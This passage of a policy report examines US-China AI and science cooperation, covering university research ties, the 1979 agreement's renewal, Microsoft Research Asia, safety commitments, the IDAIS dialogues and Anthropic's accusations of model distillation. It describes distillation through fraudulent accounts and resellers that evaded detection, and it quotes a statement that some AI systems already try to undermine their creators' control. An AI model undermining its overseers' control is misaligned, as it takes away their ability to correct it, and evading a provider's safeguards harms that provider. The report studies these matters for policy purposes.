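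The proportion of defence-linked papers varies widely between counts. It was about 23% in the committee's own search and roughly half of 5,000 papers from 2019 to 2024 in a study by the US Navy's criminal investigators. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025) reports that the committee's next inquiry found about 800 out of 1,400, or 57%. AP's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* reports that this inquiry covered a recent two-year period. The rise may be partly real, but different definitions and samples probably account for much of it.

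Such counts also can't show what China gained from a particular paper. The DOD usually funds a researcher to study a topic, and the researcher may then work with a Chinese colleague on one part of it. Investigators read only a small sample of the papers and found work on rocket fuel, tracking underwater targets and networks for coordinating drones. These examples are troubling enough to justify a closer look at defence grants, but they don't show how common such work is among the 8,829 papers.

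The report's six case studies are better evidence because they cover individuals. All six researchers held a senior post at a Chinese research institution while receiving US federal money. The one who worked on AI had received $30 million to $40 million, joined a Chinese talent recruitment programme and held a position at one of the Seven Sons.

A robotics researcher at the University of Texas at Arlington had also joined a talent programme. The university told the committee that it interviewed him in 2019 and advised him to stop, and that he then ended his ties with the programme and gave up travelling to China. He later won several more defence grants. The university dealt with the problem without banning joint work for everyone else.

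### Technology transfer against lost knowledge

Since the 1980s, US policy has left fundamental research unrestricted unless it is classified, on the theory that there is little point in guarding results that will soon be public. The committee responds that researchers learn more than they publish. People who work together also gain practical knowledge, such as why an earlier attempt failed or how to get a delicate process to work, and this can be more useful than the paper.

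That argument is strong for graphene chips, where much of the skill lies in handling materials and equipment. It is weaker for most academic AI research, because researchers can publish their code and data for others to rerun the experiment. Training a frontier model takes a lot of unpublished skill, but companies have far more of it than universities. But a Chinese defence laboratory that works with an American expert on tracking targets may learn something it could not get from a published algorithm.

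Critics also object that the exchange is lopsided. An estimated 124,350 Chinese graduate students were in the United States in 2023, compared with a reported 469 American students of all levels in China, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House committee cites a survey of more than 500 foreign scholars in China, 26% of whom had been unable to get into an archive. The authorities had questioned nearly one in ten.

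The losses from cutting ties are harder to see, but there is some evidence of them. The decline in contacts since 2018 has had "a broad adverse effect on scientific productivity across institutions and fields", according to a research group quoted by CSIS. American scientists did not replace their Chinese partners with others. CSIS links the decline partly to the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign that began in 2018, and to investigations that fell mainly on scientists of Chinese origin. Over the same period, China's joint work with the European Union kept growing. If Chinese researchers can find good partners in Europe, an American withdrawal slows China less than it would have in 1979, when China depended far more on American science.

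The United States also knows less about what Chinese laboratories are doing. This matters more in AI than it once did because China is probably only four to eight months behind. An American professor who spends two months a year in a Shenzhen laboratory learns which ideas its researchers take seriously and which they have abandoned, and little of this is published.

The effect on talent is less clear. The House report cites Intellifusion, an AI company that sells software to Chinese police forces and that the Commerce Department has blacklisted over abuses in Xinjiang. Its two founders studied at Georgia Tech and then moved back to China to start it, so closing the Shenzhen campus would not have stopped them. Barring such students from the United States would also exclude those who stay and work in American laboratories.

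On the public evidence, the case against Berkeley's institute looks strong, because the institute combined research in sensitive fields with a Chinese majority and partners in the defence industry. The case against co-writing an open AI paper with a colleague in Beijing looks much weaker. Sharing a method for making models more obedient may still help the Chinese state, as Cain feared in 2023, but publishing the method in a journal would help the state just as much.

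### The 1979 agreement and its renewal

Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China science and technology agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after the two countries established diplomatic relations. It was the first major agreement between the two governments. Carter's administration saw it partly as a way to strengthen ties with China against the Soviet Union.

The agreement sets common terms for joint work but does not require any. For example, the two sides will publish their results unless they agree otherwise. About 30 protocols and 40 smaller agreements between government agencies cover particular fields, mainly agriculture, energy and health. A joint commission under the White House science office and China's science ministry is supposed to meet every year.

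Supporters of the science agreement point to its joint health research, which included influenza tracking that improved the seasonal vaccine and a long study that helped to prevent millions of birth defects. Critics reply that China has sometimes withheld flu strains, and that in 2019 it cut off access to US-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan. In 2017 US patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents that came from projects under the agreement and that China had commercialised with no benefit to American companies.

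The agreement was due to expire in August 2023. The two governments extended it twice, by six months each time, while they negotiated. They let it lapse on 27 August 2024 and signed a renewal on 13 December, five weeks before Joe Biden left office. They backdated the new five-year term to the day of the lapse, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024), so it runs until August 2029.

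The State Department told reporters that the new text covers only basic research and excludes work on developing critical and emerging technologies (McKenzie, 2024, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*). In *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*, a report in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, Lan (2024) named AI and semiconductors among the excluded fields. The agreement still covers climate, oceanography, geology and the collection of flu and air quality data.

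A lawyer might argue that AI safety research does not count as "developing" AI, so the exclusion allows it. The Chinese wording gives less support to this reading. The renewal also came with closer review of joint projects inside the US government, the South China Morning Post reported, so a US agency that wanted to try such research would have to satisfy other departments.

The renewal also limited the agreement to work between the two governments, whereas the old text had covered universities and private scholars too. China had always read the old agreement as general support for scientific exchange, while the United States thought it governed only its own agencies' work. CSIS was unsure whether the change would affect cooperation in practice. China IPR objected to the change because private researchers are often more exposed than officials when relations worsen.

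American negotiators got some of what they wanted. The two governments must now make their best efforts to let each other's scientists enter and leave, and neither should arbitrarily detain them or ban them from leaving. An annex provides for exchanging government data on equal terms. Such exchanges had become harder since China passed its Data Security Law in 2021.

Even the parts that remain have gaps. The new text does not require the two sides to tell each other about patents from joint projects. China IPR also noted that the English version makes joint work subject to each country's "laws and regulations", while the Chinese version uses a word for lower-ranking rules that do not bind courts. The writer feared that a Chinese ministry could use such rules to restore the old terms on who owns improvements.

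The result seemed unpopular in Washington. The State Department itself stressed its "significant concerns" about China's science strategy in a statement carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, accused the Biden administration of tying its successor's hands. In April 2025, press reports suggested that the State Department would close the office that handles such agreements.

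A year later the House Oversight Committee was investigating gaps in the government's tracking of science agreements, especially those with China. Members wrote to the State Department that agencies need not report their smaller agreements with China and that no central system tracks them (House Oversight Committee, 2026). They called this a threat to national security. Congress was partly to blame for the gap because in 2016 it repealed a requirement for a report every two years on how the agreement benefited China's economy and military.

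### Plans for a joint institute and bills against joint work

A joint AI institute would have a precedent in clean energy. In 2009 the US Department of Energy and China's science ministry created the US-China Clean Energy Research Center. It ran for ten years, worked on subjects such as electric vehicles, and involved more than 1,000 people from American universities, national laboratories and companies. Officials on both sides praised it, and a former Chinese science minister called it a model project under the 1979 agreement. Some American companies complained that it focused on commercial technology, gave away basic intellectual property and helped China get ahead in electric cars.

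An AI institute that built models would probably face the same complaint, though one that only tested them or studied their failures would be less likely to. The energy centre also depended on high-level political support, which is harder to find for AI now that both governments treat it as a contest.

In May 2023, OpenAI's founders suggested something much larger, a single project set up by major governments. They did not say who would pay for it or whether China would take part, and no such project followed. It would have required far more of the two countries than a research institute, because American companies would have had to contribute their most valuable work.

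CSIS proposed that universities and scholarly associations publicly endorse the science agreement and promise to follow its principles of openness and reciprocity in their own work with China. This would require no new money or treaty. It would give AI researchers a shared standard to cite when a university or congressional committee asked about a project, but it would not protect them from a change in the law.

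The SAFE Research Act, which was before Congress in 2025, would deny federal science and engineering money to researchers who work with institutions that are controlled by a foreign adversary and pose a security risk. It would also stop DOD funding for universities that partner with such institutions, and require researchers to disclose their joint work, travel and posts abroad. The House added the bill to its annual defence bill, which it passed on 10 September 2025. Moolenaar said the bill "will end joint institutes" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *In New Report, Moolenaar and Walberg Identify More University Partnerships*, 2025).

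The DETERRENT Act would make universities disclose more about foreign gifts and contracts. Existing law requires them to report those of $250,000 or more, but many have not done so. The House passed the bill in March 2025 by 241 votes to 169, and in September it was still pending in the Senate.

Neither bill would make joint research a crime, as Cain had wanted for some corporate projects. The SAFE Research Act would instead withhold federal grants, which may be nearly as effective, since most American academic scientists depend on them. Its effect on AI research would depend on which Chinese universities the government considered a risk. If officials used the committee's broad definition of the defence base, an American could lose a federal grant for writing a paper on AI safety with someone at Tsinghua. A shorter list of military universities would not affect most such work.

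Most of the surviving contacts are smaller and less directly tied to laboratory research. In March 2026, students from Yale and Renmin University met in Beijing to discuss AI governance, according to CGTN's *Shifting tech landscape* (2026). CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, also listed a seminar for teachers on AI literacy and robotics, and meetings of young engineers in Hong Kong that covered AI in healthcare.

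## Cooperation between companies

Microsoft has employed Chinese computer scientists at a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998, and has kept it open while American universities gave up their institutes. Other companies have tried to cooperate more loosely, by joining the same industry bodies or signing similar safety commitments.

### Microsoft Research Asia

Microsoft Research Asia began as Microsoft Research China, a laboratory led by the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee. Unlike the university institutes, it has no Chinese co-owner. Microsoft pays for the work and owns the results, and China gains jobs, training and whatever the researchers publish.

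Its best-known publication is probably ResNet, a 2015 design for neural networks with many layers. Until then, adding layers beyond a certain point had made networks perform worse, even on their training data. The four researchers added shortcuts that carry data past a few layers at a time, so those layers only have to learn a correction to what they receive. Large language models in both countries still use these shortcuts.

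Many of the staff later joined or founded Chinese companies. Lee founded the developer 01.AI, and Sun Jian, one of the ResNet researchers, led research at the face-recognition company Megvii. Former staff also include senior leaders at SenseTime and DeepSeek, according to The Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China but AI boom helps it keep a window*, a Reuters report from August 2026. Leiphone's *我所知道的张磊*, a Chinese feature on the laboratory's early years, describes how two of the laboratory's teams competed around 2002 to write the better face-detection software. Colin Huang, who founded the shopping company Pinduoduo, and Zhu Long, a founder of the face-recognition company Yitu, regarded the researcher Zhang Lei as a mentor.

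The United States blacklisted SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, so this history gives some support to critics such as Cain. The companies could have read the laboratory's papers anyway, but by hiring people Microsoft had trained, they also gained the unpublished know-how that worried the House committee.

Since then, Microsoft has narrowed what the laboratory may do. Brad Smith, the company's president, told US lawmakers in 2023 that Microsoft did no research in China on quantum computing or other sensitive technologies. US export controls also limit which advanced chips and AI models Microsoft's engineers in China can use.

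Microsoft also began moving people out of China. In June 2023 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory was seeking visas to send some of its best AI researchers to Vancouver, which could affect 20 to 40 staff, according to JW Insights' *Microsoft plans to move top AI experts from China to Canada*. Days later the laboratory denied that it was leaving China, according to Pandaily's *Microsoft Research Asia Refutes Rumors of Relocating from China to Canada* (2023). Two people told Reuters that Microsoft had considered closing the laboratory but decided to relocate some of its top talent instead.

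In 2024 Microsoft offered 1,000 of its top engineers in China a transfer to the United States or one of three other Western countries. Only about a third accepted. Many senior engineers instead left for Chinese universities and technology companies, where they could do advanced research and stay near their families. At least for those people, Microsoft's retreat seems to have sped up the transfer of skills that American policy was trying to slow.

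The laboratory was still operating in 2026. Microsoft Research Asia's *About us* lists sites in Beijing, Shanghai, Vancouver, Tokyo, Singapore and Hong Kong. The Singapore site opened in July 2025. Microsoft told Reuters that it remained committed to the Chinese market, which brought in only 1.5% of its revenue. On 28 September 2026 Microsoft named Zhang Qi to chair its Asia-Pacific research and development group after Wang Yongdong retired, according to Sina's *紫竹高新区企业| 微软公司任命张祺博士为微软亚太研发集团主席* (2026).

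### Baidu and the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI is a consortium of companies, nonprofits and research organisations that discusses problems such as privacy and biased algorithms. Large American technology companies founded it in 2016, and in 2018 it announced its first Chinese member, the search company Baidu.

Baidu left the Partnership on AI in 2020. According to Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020), Baidu said it was discussing a renewal, and the Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, said the company had blamed a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021. It does not appear to have rejoined.

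The dues can't have been much of a burden for Baidu. Wired's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) estimated that each of the 23 corporate members paid in the low to mid six figures, based on the Partnership's projected revenue of $8.1 million. An even split would have been about $350,000 each, or roughly 0.002% of Baidu's 2019 revenue. A company cutting costs early in the pandemic might still have dropped a membership that brought it little. But US-China relations had also worsened, and Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Wired that China and AI had become "a hot potato" after Baidu joined. No other Chinese company had become a member, so Baidu's exit left the Partnership "without a Chinese presence", according to *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*.

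### The Frontier Model Forum

No Chinese company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum's director named the same six companies as members in *The AI Security Landscape*, her testimony to Congress in June 2026. The news list on the forum's *Publications* page, which runs into the summer of 2026, records no later addition.

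The Frontier Model Forum's rules do not exclude Chinese companies. Its *Membership* page lists the requirements for joining, which include proof that a company can build or deploy frontier models, published guidelines for managing their risks, review processes that can delay a release, support for outside research, and three years of funding. DeepSeek or Alibaba could probably meet the capability requirement, but the safety requirements would be harder because few Chinese developers have published the kind of risk policy that the Forum expects.

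The Forum's recent work would make Chinese membership awkward. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used it since early 2026 to share information about Chinese competitors that extract results from their models. The founders set up the Forum to address dangers that all developers face, but it now also helps its members defend themselves against companies that might otherwise have applied to join.

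### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

At an AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to voluntary promises that the UK government and South Korea had negotiated. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese signatory. Singer (2025) noted in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. The list of signatories grew in February 2025, according to an update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and MLex (2025) reported a significant increase in Chinese companies. MiniMax and 01.AI were among the additions.

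In December 2024 China's AI Industry Alliance, which the industry ministry guides, published its own commitments with 17 signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Moonshot AI was not on this first list. The table compares the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) with the China AI Industry Alliance's text (2024) and gives clause numbers in brackets.

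| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility inside the company | Assign roles and resources, and keep reviewing them (VI) | Name a leader for AI safety and set up specialist teams (I) |
| Assessing risk | Before release and, as appropriate, before and during training (I) | Throughout development and deployment (I) |
| Limits on risk | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them and give examples (II) | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" (I) |
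| When a model exceeds the limits | Follow a process fixed in advance and, in the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model (IV) | No equivalent |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats (preamble) | Red-teaming before each release or update, and tests in fields such as healthcare, finance and law (II) |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights (III, preamble) | Guard against poisoned training data, protect users' data, and test infrastructure for weaknesses (III, IV) |
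| Open-source models | No equivalent | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" (I) |
| Openness | Publish a safety framework and report on how the company applies it, with some exceptions (preamble, VII) | Disclose safety measures and the model's abilities, limits and risks (V) |
| Outsiders' role | Explain how governments, academics and others take part in assessments (VIII) | Accept oversight by "all stakeholders" (preamble) |
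| Research | Keep improving risk assessment, and study risks to society (V, preamble) | Study risks from agents and robots, and share the findings publicly (VI) |

Both texts require red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its faults. The most important difference, shown in the fourth row, is that only the Seoul signatories promised to stop. Singer suggested that such red lines may have seemed too restrictive while Beijing was trying to show companies that it welcomed AI. Another possible reason is that Chinese regulators already decide whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public, so a promise to hold one back would add less there than in the United States.

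The Chinese text is more specific than the Seoul commitments about data and infrastructure, and it has a clause on open-source models, which the Seoul commitments do not cover. That clause matters especially for Chinese developers, although the word "appropriate" lets each company decide what to do before it publishes a model's weights.

Neither text requires an American company to share information with a Chinese one. The Seoul signatories promised to "work toward information sharing" without saying with whom. They also promised to give details they could not publish to trusted bodies, including their home governments, so American companies would report to Washington and Chinese companies to Beijing.

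The Chinese commitments are voluntary, but signatories have reason to treat them as a sign of what the state may later require. The think tank that announced them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, belongs to the industry ministry. According to Singer, an earlier pledge by the same alliance preceded Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

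The companies that signed the Seoul commitments pledged to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. In December 2025 METR, an American organisation that evaluates frontier models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese. Ten months after the deadline, the Chinese signatories Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had therefore apparently still not published one, and neither had IBM or Samsung.

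The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Max Tegmark leads, made a broader assessment in July 2025, when its expert panel graded seven developers on 33 indicators using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Zhipu and DeepSeek each received an F, while Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. Both Chinese companies rose to a D in the December 2025 assessment.

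These grades measure general safety practice, not compliance with each commitment. The institute also acknowledged that its criteria reward self-regulation and public disclosure, which are less common in China, where companies answer more directly to the state. An F may therefore partly reflect China's different system, but it also means that outsiders could see little evidence of safety work.

The main evidence on whether Chinese companies have kept their commitments comes from the signatories themselves. In July 2025 DeepSeek and other large companies published accounts of how they had carried out their promises, and the alliance then set out a plan for further work. These accounts show that the companies had not forgotten the commitments, but the companies chose what to report, and no outside body seems to have tested their claims.

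AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also questioned whether CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, was a serious commitment or "mostly talk". An American observer could ask the same about many of the Seoul signatories.

### The distillation accusations

American developers have little trust in Chinese ones, mainly because of distillation. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and using new methods to avoid detection, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

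Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000, or less than 1%. Claude isn't sold in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers who spread the traffic over thousands of accounts.

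Anthropic said it identified the users by comparing internet addresses and technical data attached to the requests, and that some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and were active in sync, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

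Some of the requests were for Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which a developer can use to train its own model to reason. DeepSeek also allegedly asked for politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and Party leaders. This is relevant to the argument that followed Altman's speech, because it would mean using an American company's model to make a Chinese one better at avoiding forbidden subjects.

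The accusations grew over the year. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts since April. In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of a further 23 million exchanges between May and July. According to *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (Free Press Journal), Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed live questions from their own customers to Claude. Moonshot then allegedly presented the answers as its own model's and used the exchanges for training.

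If that is true, DeepSeek also broke the Chinese commitments, whose third clause allows access to users' data only for authorised purposes. Anthropic said the forwarded material included live credentials for a Russian government database and records from a Chinese police system. Chinese regulators would have reason to care about this whatever they think of distillation.

On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cyber defence agency accused six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government likely knew. They described how companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*.

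The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not answer questions about the June letter, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The Straits Times reported in *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* that Moonshot declined to comment on the September advisory and that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not immediately respond.

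China's commerce ministry answered instead, calling the accusations groundless and saying that distillation was a neutral method that American companies also used (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Global Times). It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry had claimed in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

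The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic calls it legitimate when a company distils its own models. But the ministry didn't address the fake accounts in its reply. Many Chinese models have open weights, so an American developer that trains on their outputs usually doesn't need to deceive anyone.

Public evidence suggests that some Chinese developers probably used Claude in breach of its terms. Anthropic's account is detailed, and other companies corroborated parts of it. But Anthropic competes with the accused, supports export controls and has not released the underlying records. The claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models is much less certain, because none of these disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* pointed out.

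Chinese companies can legally buy OpenAI's models from Microsoft, although OpenAI itself has blocked access from China since 2024. ByteDance is on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, and Tencent, Ant Group and Meituan are also large customers, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models*. Microsoft runs the models outside China, in places such as Singapore, because it fears theft. It uses automated monitoring but does not watch Chinese customers more closely than others. OpenAI has complained privately that Microsoft does too little to prevent copying.

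### The June 2026 suspension

Martin (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to stop foreign nationals from using its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the order applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone. Restricting them by nationality would have required knowing every user's citizenship, a problem that Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned other developers to prepare for.

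The restriction was temporary, and Chinese companies lost no access because Anthropic had not been willing to sell them the models. The order mattered more for possible cooperation. While it applied, a Chinese scientist at an American university could not lawfully use either model, even to study its safety. An American company that wanted to offer a foreign partner access for testing would now have to warn that the US government could withdraw it at short notice.

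Allies have felt some of the same pressure. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report from September that Anthropic had declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model to test before release. British officials feared that companies were going along with American protectionism. Global Times had an obvious interest in repeating the report, but if a close ally can lose early access, a Chinese laboratory has little chance of getting it.

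### What developers tell each other now

American developers exchange confidential safety information. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards (*FMF Information-Sharing*). The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that the information-sharing system handled information about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

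No American and Chinese developers appear to have a comparable arrangement. Competition law makes even the exchange among American companies difficult. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that a legal opinion allowing companies to share some information did not cover details that might reveal their business or affect prices, which has made them cautious about cooperating against distillation. In July 2025, the Trump administration proposed a government-led centre through which companies could warn each other and federal agencies of new threats. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to be a member of that centre either.

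Chinese and American developers therefore learn about each other's safety work mostly from published papers and model documentation. They can share a new training method this way, but publication is a poor way to pass on an urgent warning. If DeepSeek found a jailbreak that also worked on Claude, it could write to Anthropic or post the details online, where attackers would also see them. Anthropic would have the same choice if it found a flaw in DeepSeek's model, and DeepSeek could not fix the copies that users had already downloaded.

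## Meetings between American and Chinese scientists

American and Chinese developers seldom warn each other directly, but scientists and former officials from the two countries have been meeting to discuss AI since about 2018. Some of these unofficial (Track 2) talks deal with weapons, and others with AI systems that might escape human control. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants have signed a joint statement at each of their five meetings since 2023.

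### What unofficial talks can do

If a serving official suggests an idea in a negotiation, the other side may treat it as a government offer, but a government can disown an idea that a retired official suggests in unofficial talks. David Edelman, a former US official who now takes part in such talks, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" and can take up some of the ideas or none. He also said that serving officials have no time for 100-hour discussions or 50-page studies of every question.

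DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes one series of meetings on military AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined the series around 2020, when the group was working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. He found that the two sides had been misunderstanding each other. One said "system" where the other said "platform", and they only realized how far apart they were after both had written down their definitions.

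The group also played out a fictional crisis between two countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, in which one country's weapon kills the other's pilot and the weapon's owner says an algorithm made a mistake. The participants soon saw that nobody would believe this during a tense period unless the owner had already done a lot of work on safety standards and openness. A former senior US official in the group said that the Chinese had come to discuss broad principles and became willing to go into detail because of the exercise. The group then drafted standards for testing weapons and for investigating accidents, since neither country would let the other's government lead an investigation into its armed forces.

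The results of the meetings reach Washington mainly through personal contacts. The American team met Pentagon officials before its May 2024 meeting in Thailand and planned to see them again afterwards. One participant said that former officials can "debrief over a beer" with their old colleagues, and that he hoped the Chinese participants did the same. The Americans therefore largely have to trust that their ideas reach Beijing.

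A contributor to China-US Focus expected unofficial talks on military AI to remain the most productive, because they deal with practical matters, and thought a formal treaty unlikely any time soon.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a dialogue on AI and national security since about 2019. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the meetings, which took place in neutral countries. The participants said little in public for the first five years, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to discuss the subject themselves.

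They set out their conclusions in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, shortly before the first official talks in May 2024. The two teams agreed that weapons using AI should comply with international law, including the rules on sparing civilians and avoiding disproportionate harm, and that people should supervise or control them. They also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, a position the two presidents affirmed in November 2024.

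The teams also began to publish a glossary. Its first six entries covered weapons in general, lethality, unmanned and autonomous systems, the difference between autonomy and automation, and how people and machines interact. The teams compared the two governments' published definitions rather than writing shared ones, because a vague compromise would have hidden the disagreements.

Autonomous weapons show why this is useful. The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further human action. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations, China described the weapons it considered unacceptable as ones that, among other conditions, nobody can stop after launch. A ban based on the Chinese description would leave out most of the weapons the Pentagon calls autonomous, and the two governments could sign a ban with quite different weapons in mind.

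The dialogue was still running in the summer of 2026, when Edelman and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua spoke together at a UN conference in Geneva. By then the concerns had widened to include terrorists and criminals using AI for hacking or biological weapons. Ryan Hass, who leads the Brookings side with Edelman, said that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing before progress came in sudden steps.

### The five IDAIS meetings

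The founders of IDAIS were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The four scientists held the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house, and released the statement just before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park.

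CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the text of the proposal and the names of its 19 signatories, four of whom worked at Chinese institutions. The signatories wanted governments to register every model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. Independent auditors would examine frontier developers. If a system crossed an agreed red line, its operators would have to immediately shut down the system and all its copies. The signatories also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

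The shutdown rule would be very hard to apply to open models because nobody can recall the copies. China later took the lead in open models, so the proposals on open-source copies would have affected Chinese companies more than most American ones.

BAAI, the institute that had invited Sam Altman the year before, was the local partner for the March 2024 meeting in Beijing. Thirteen of the 24 signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* worked in China, including Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang. No employee of a leading American developer signed. The participants agreed on five red lines and a way to enforce them. Countries would require their developers to respect the lines, and only countries that passed an international audit would keep full access to world markets.

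That September the group met in Venice to work out how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals. National safety authorities would agree on emergency plans, incident reporting and "tripwires". A developer whose model crossed an early-warning threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists the system is safe. Governments and philanthropists would fund research on verification, so that states could eventually check one another's claims.

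The Venice signatories asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation separate from their competition over AI capabilities. Thirty-one people signed, including Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist.

At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some AI systems already showed "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts". Earlier, they had described loss of control mainly as a future danger. They asked for safety assurance from developers, red lines that other countries could verify, and research on systems designed to be safe from the start. Concordia AI, a safety organisation whose head signed the statement, noted the greater urgency in its newsletter *Special Edition* but found that much else repeated earlier meetings.

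About half of the 32 Shanghai signatories came from Chinese institutions. Two worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the think tank behind the Chinese companies' safety commitments. Another was a co-founder of StepFun, which US agencies accused of distillation in 2026.

The London meeting of April 2026 shifted the focus to criminals, terrorists and lone individuals who use AI for hacking or biological attacks. The full statement appears in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories expected people with few resources to gain some of a state's hacking abilities within a year, and said some damage was now likely. They mentioned loss of control only as one of the wider risks to come.

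The London text also asked for different things, and it proposed neither red lines nor a global regulator. Each leading AI country would develop its own capacity to test models for dangerous skills, and governments and developers would set thresholds at which a release must be delayed. Developers would give trusted defenders early access so that they could repair software first. The signatories wanted a legal agreement because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough, and they said the United States and China had a particular duty to coordinate.

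This programme was more modest than the one in Venice, and probably more realistic. A country can test models and screen orders for synthetic DNA without trusting its rival, and it benefits even if the rival does nothing. The forecast about hacking looks reasonable so far, given what GLM-5.3 could do within months of the meeting.

### Could anyone test the red lines?

The Beijing signatories wanted scientists to develop tests before any system came close to crossing a red line. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would make developers responsible for showing that their systems will not cross the lines, using thorough experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This kind of evidence suits some of the lines much better than others.

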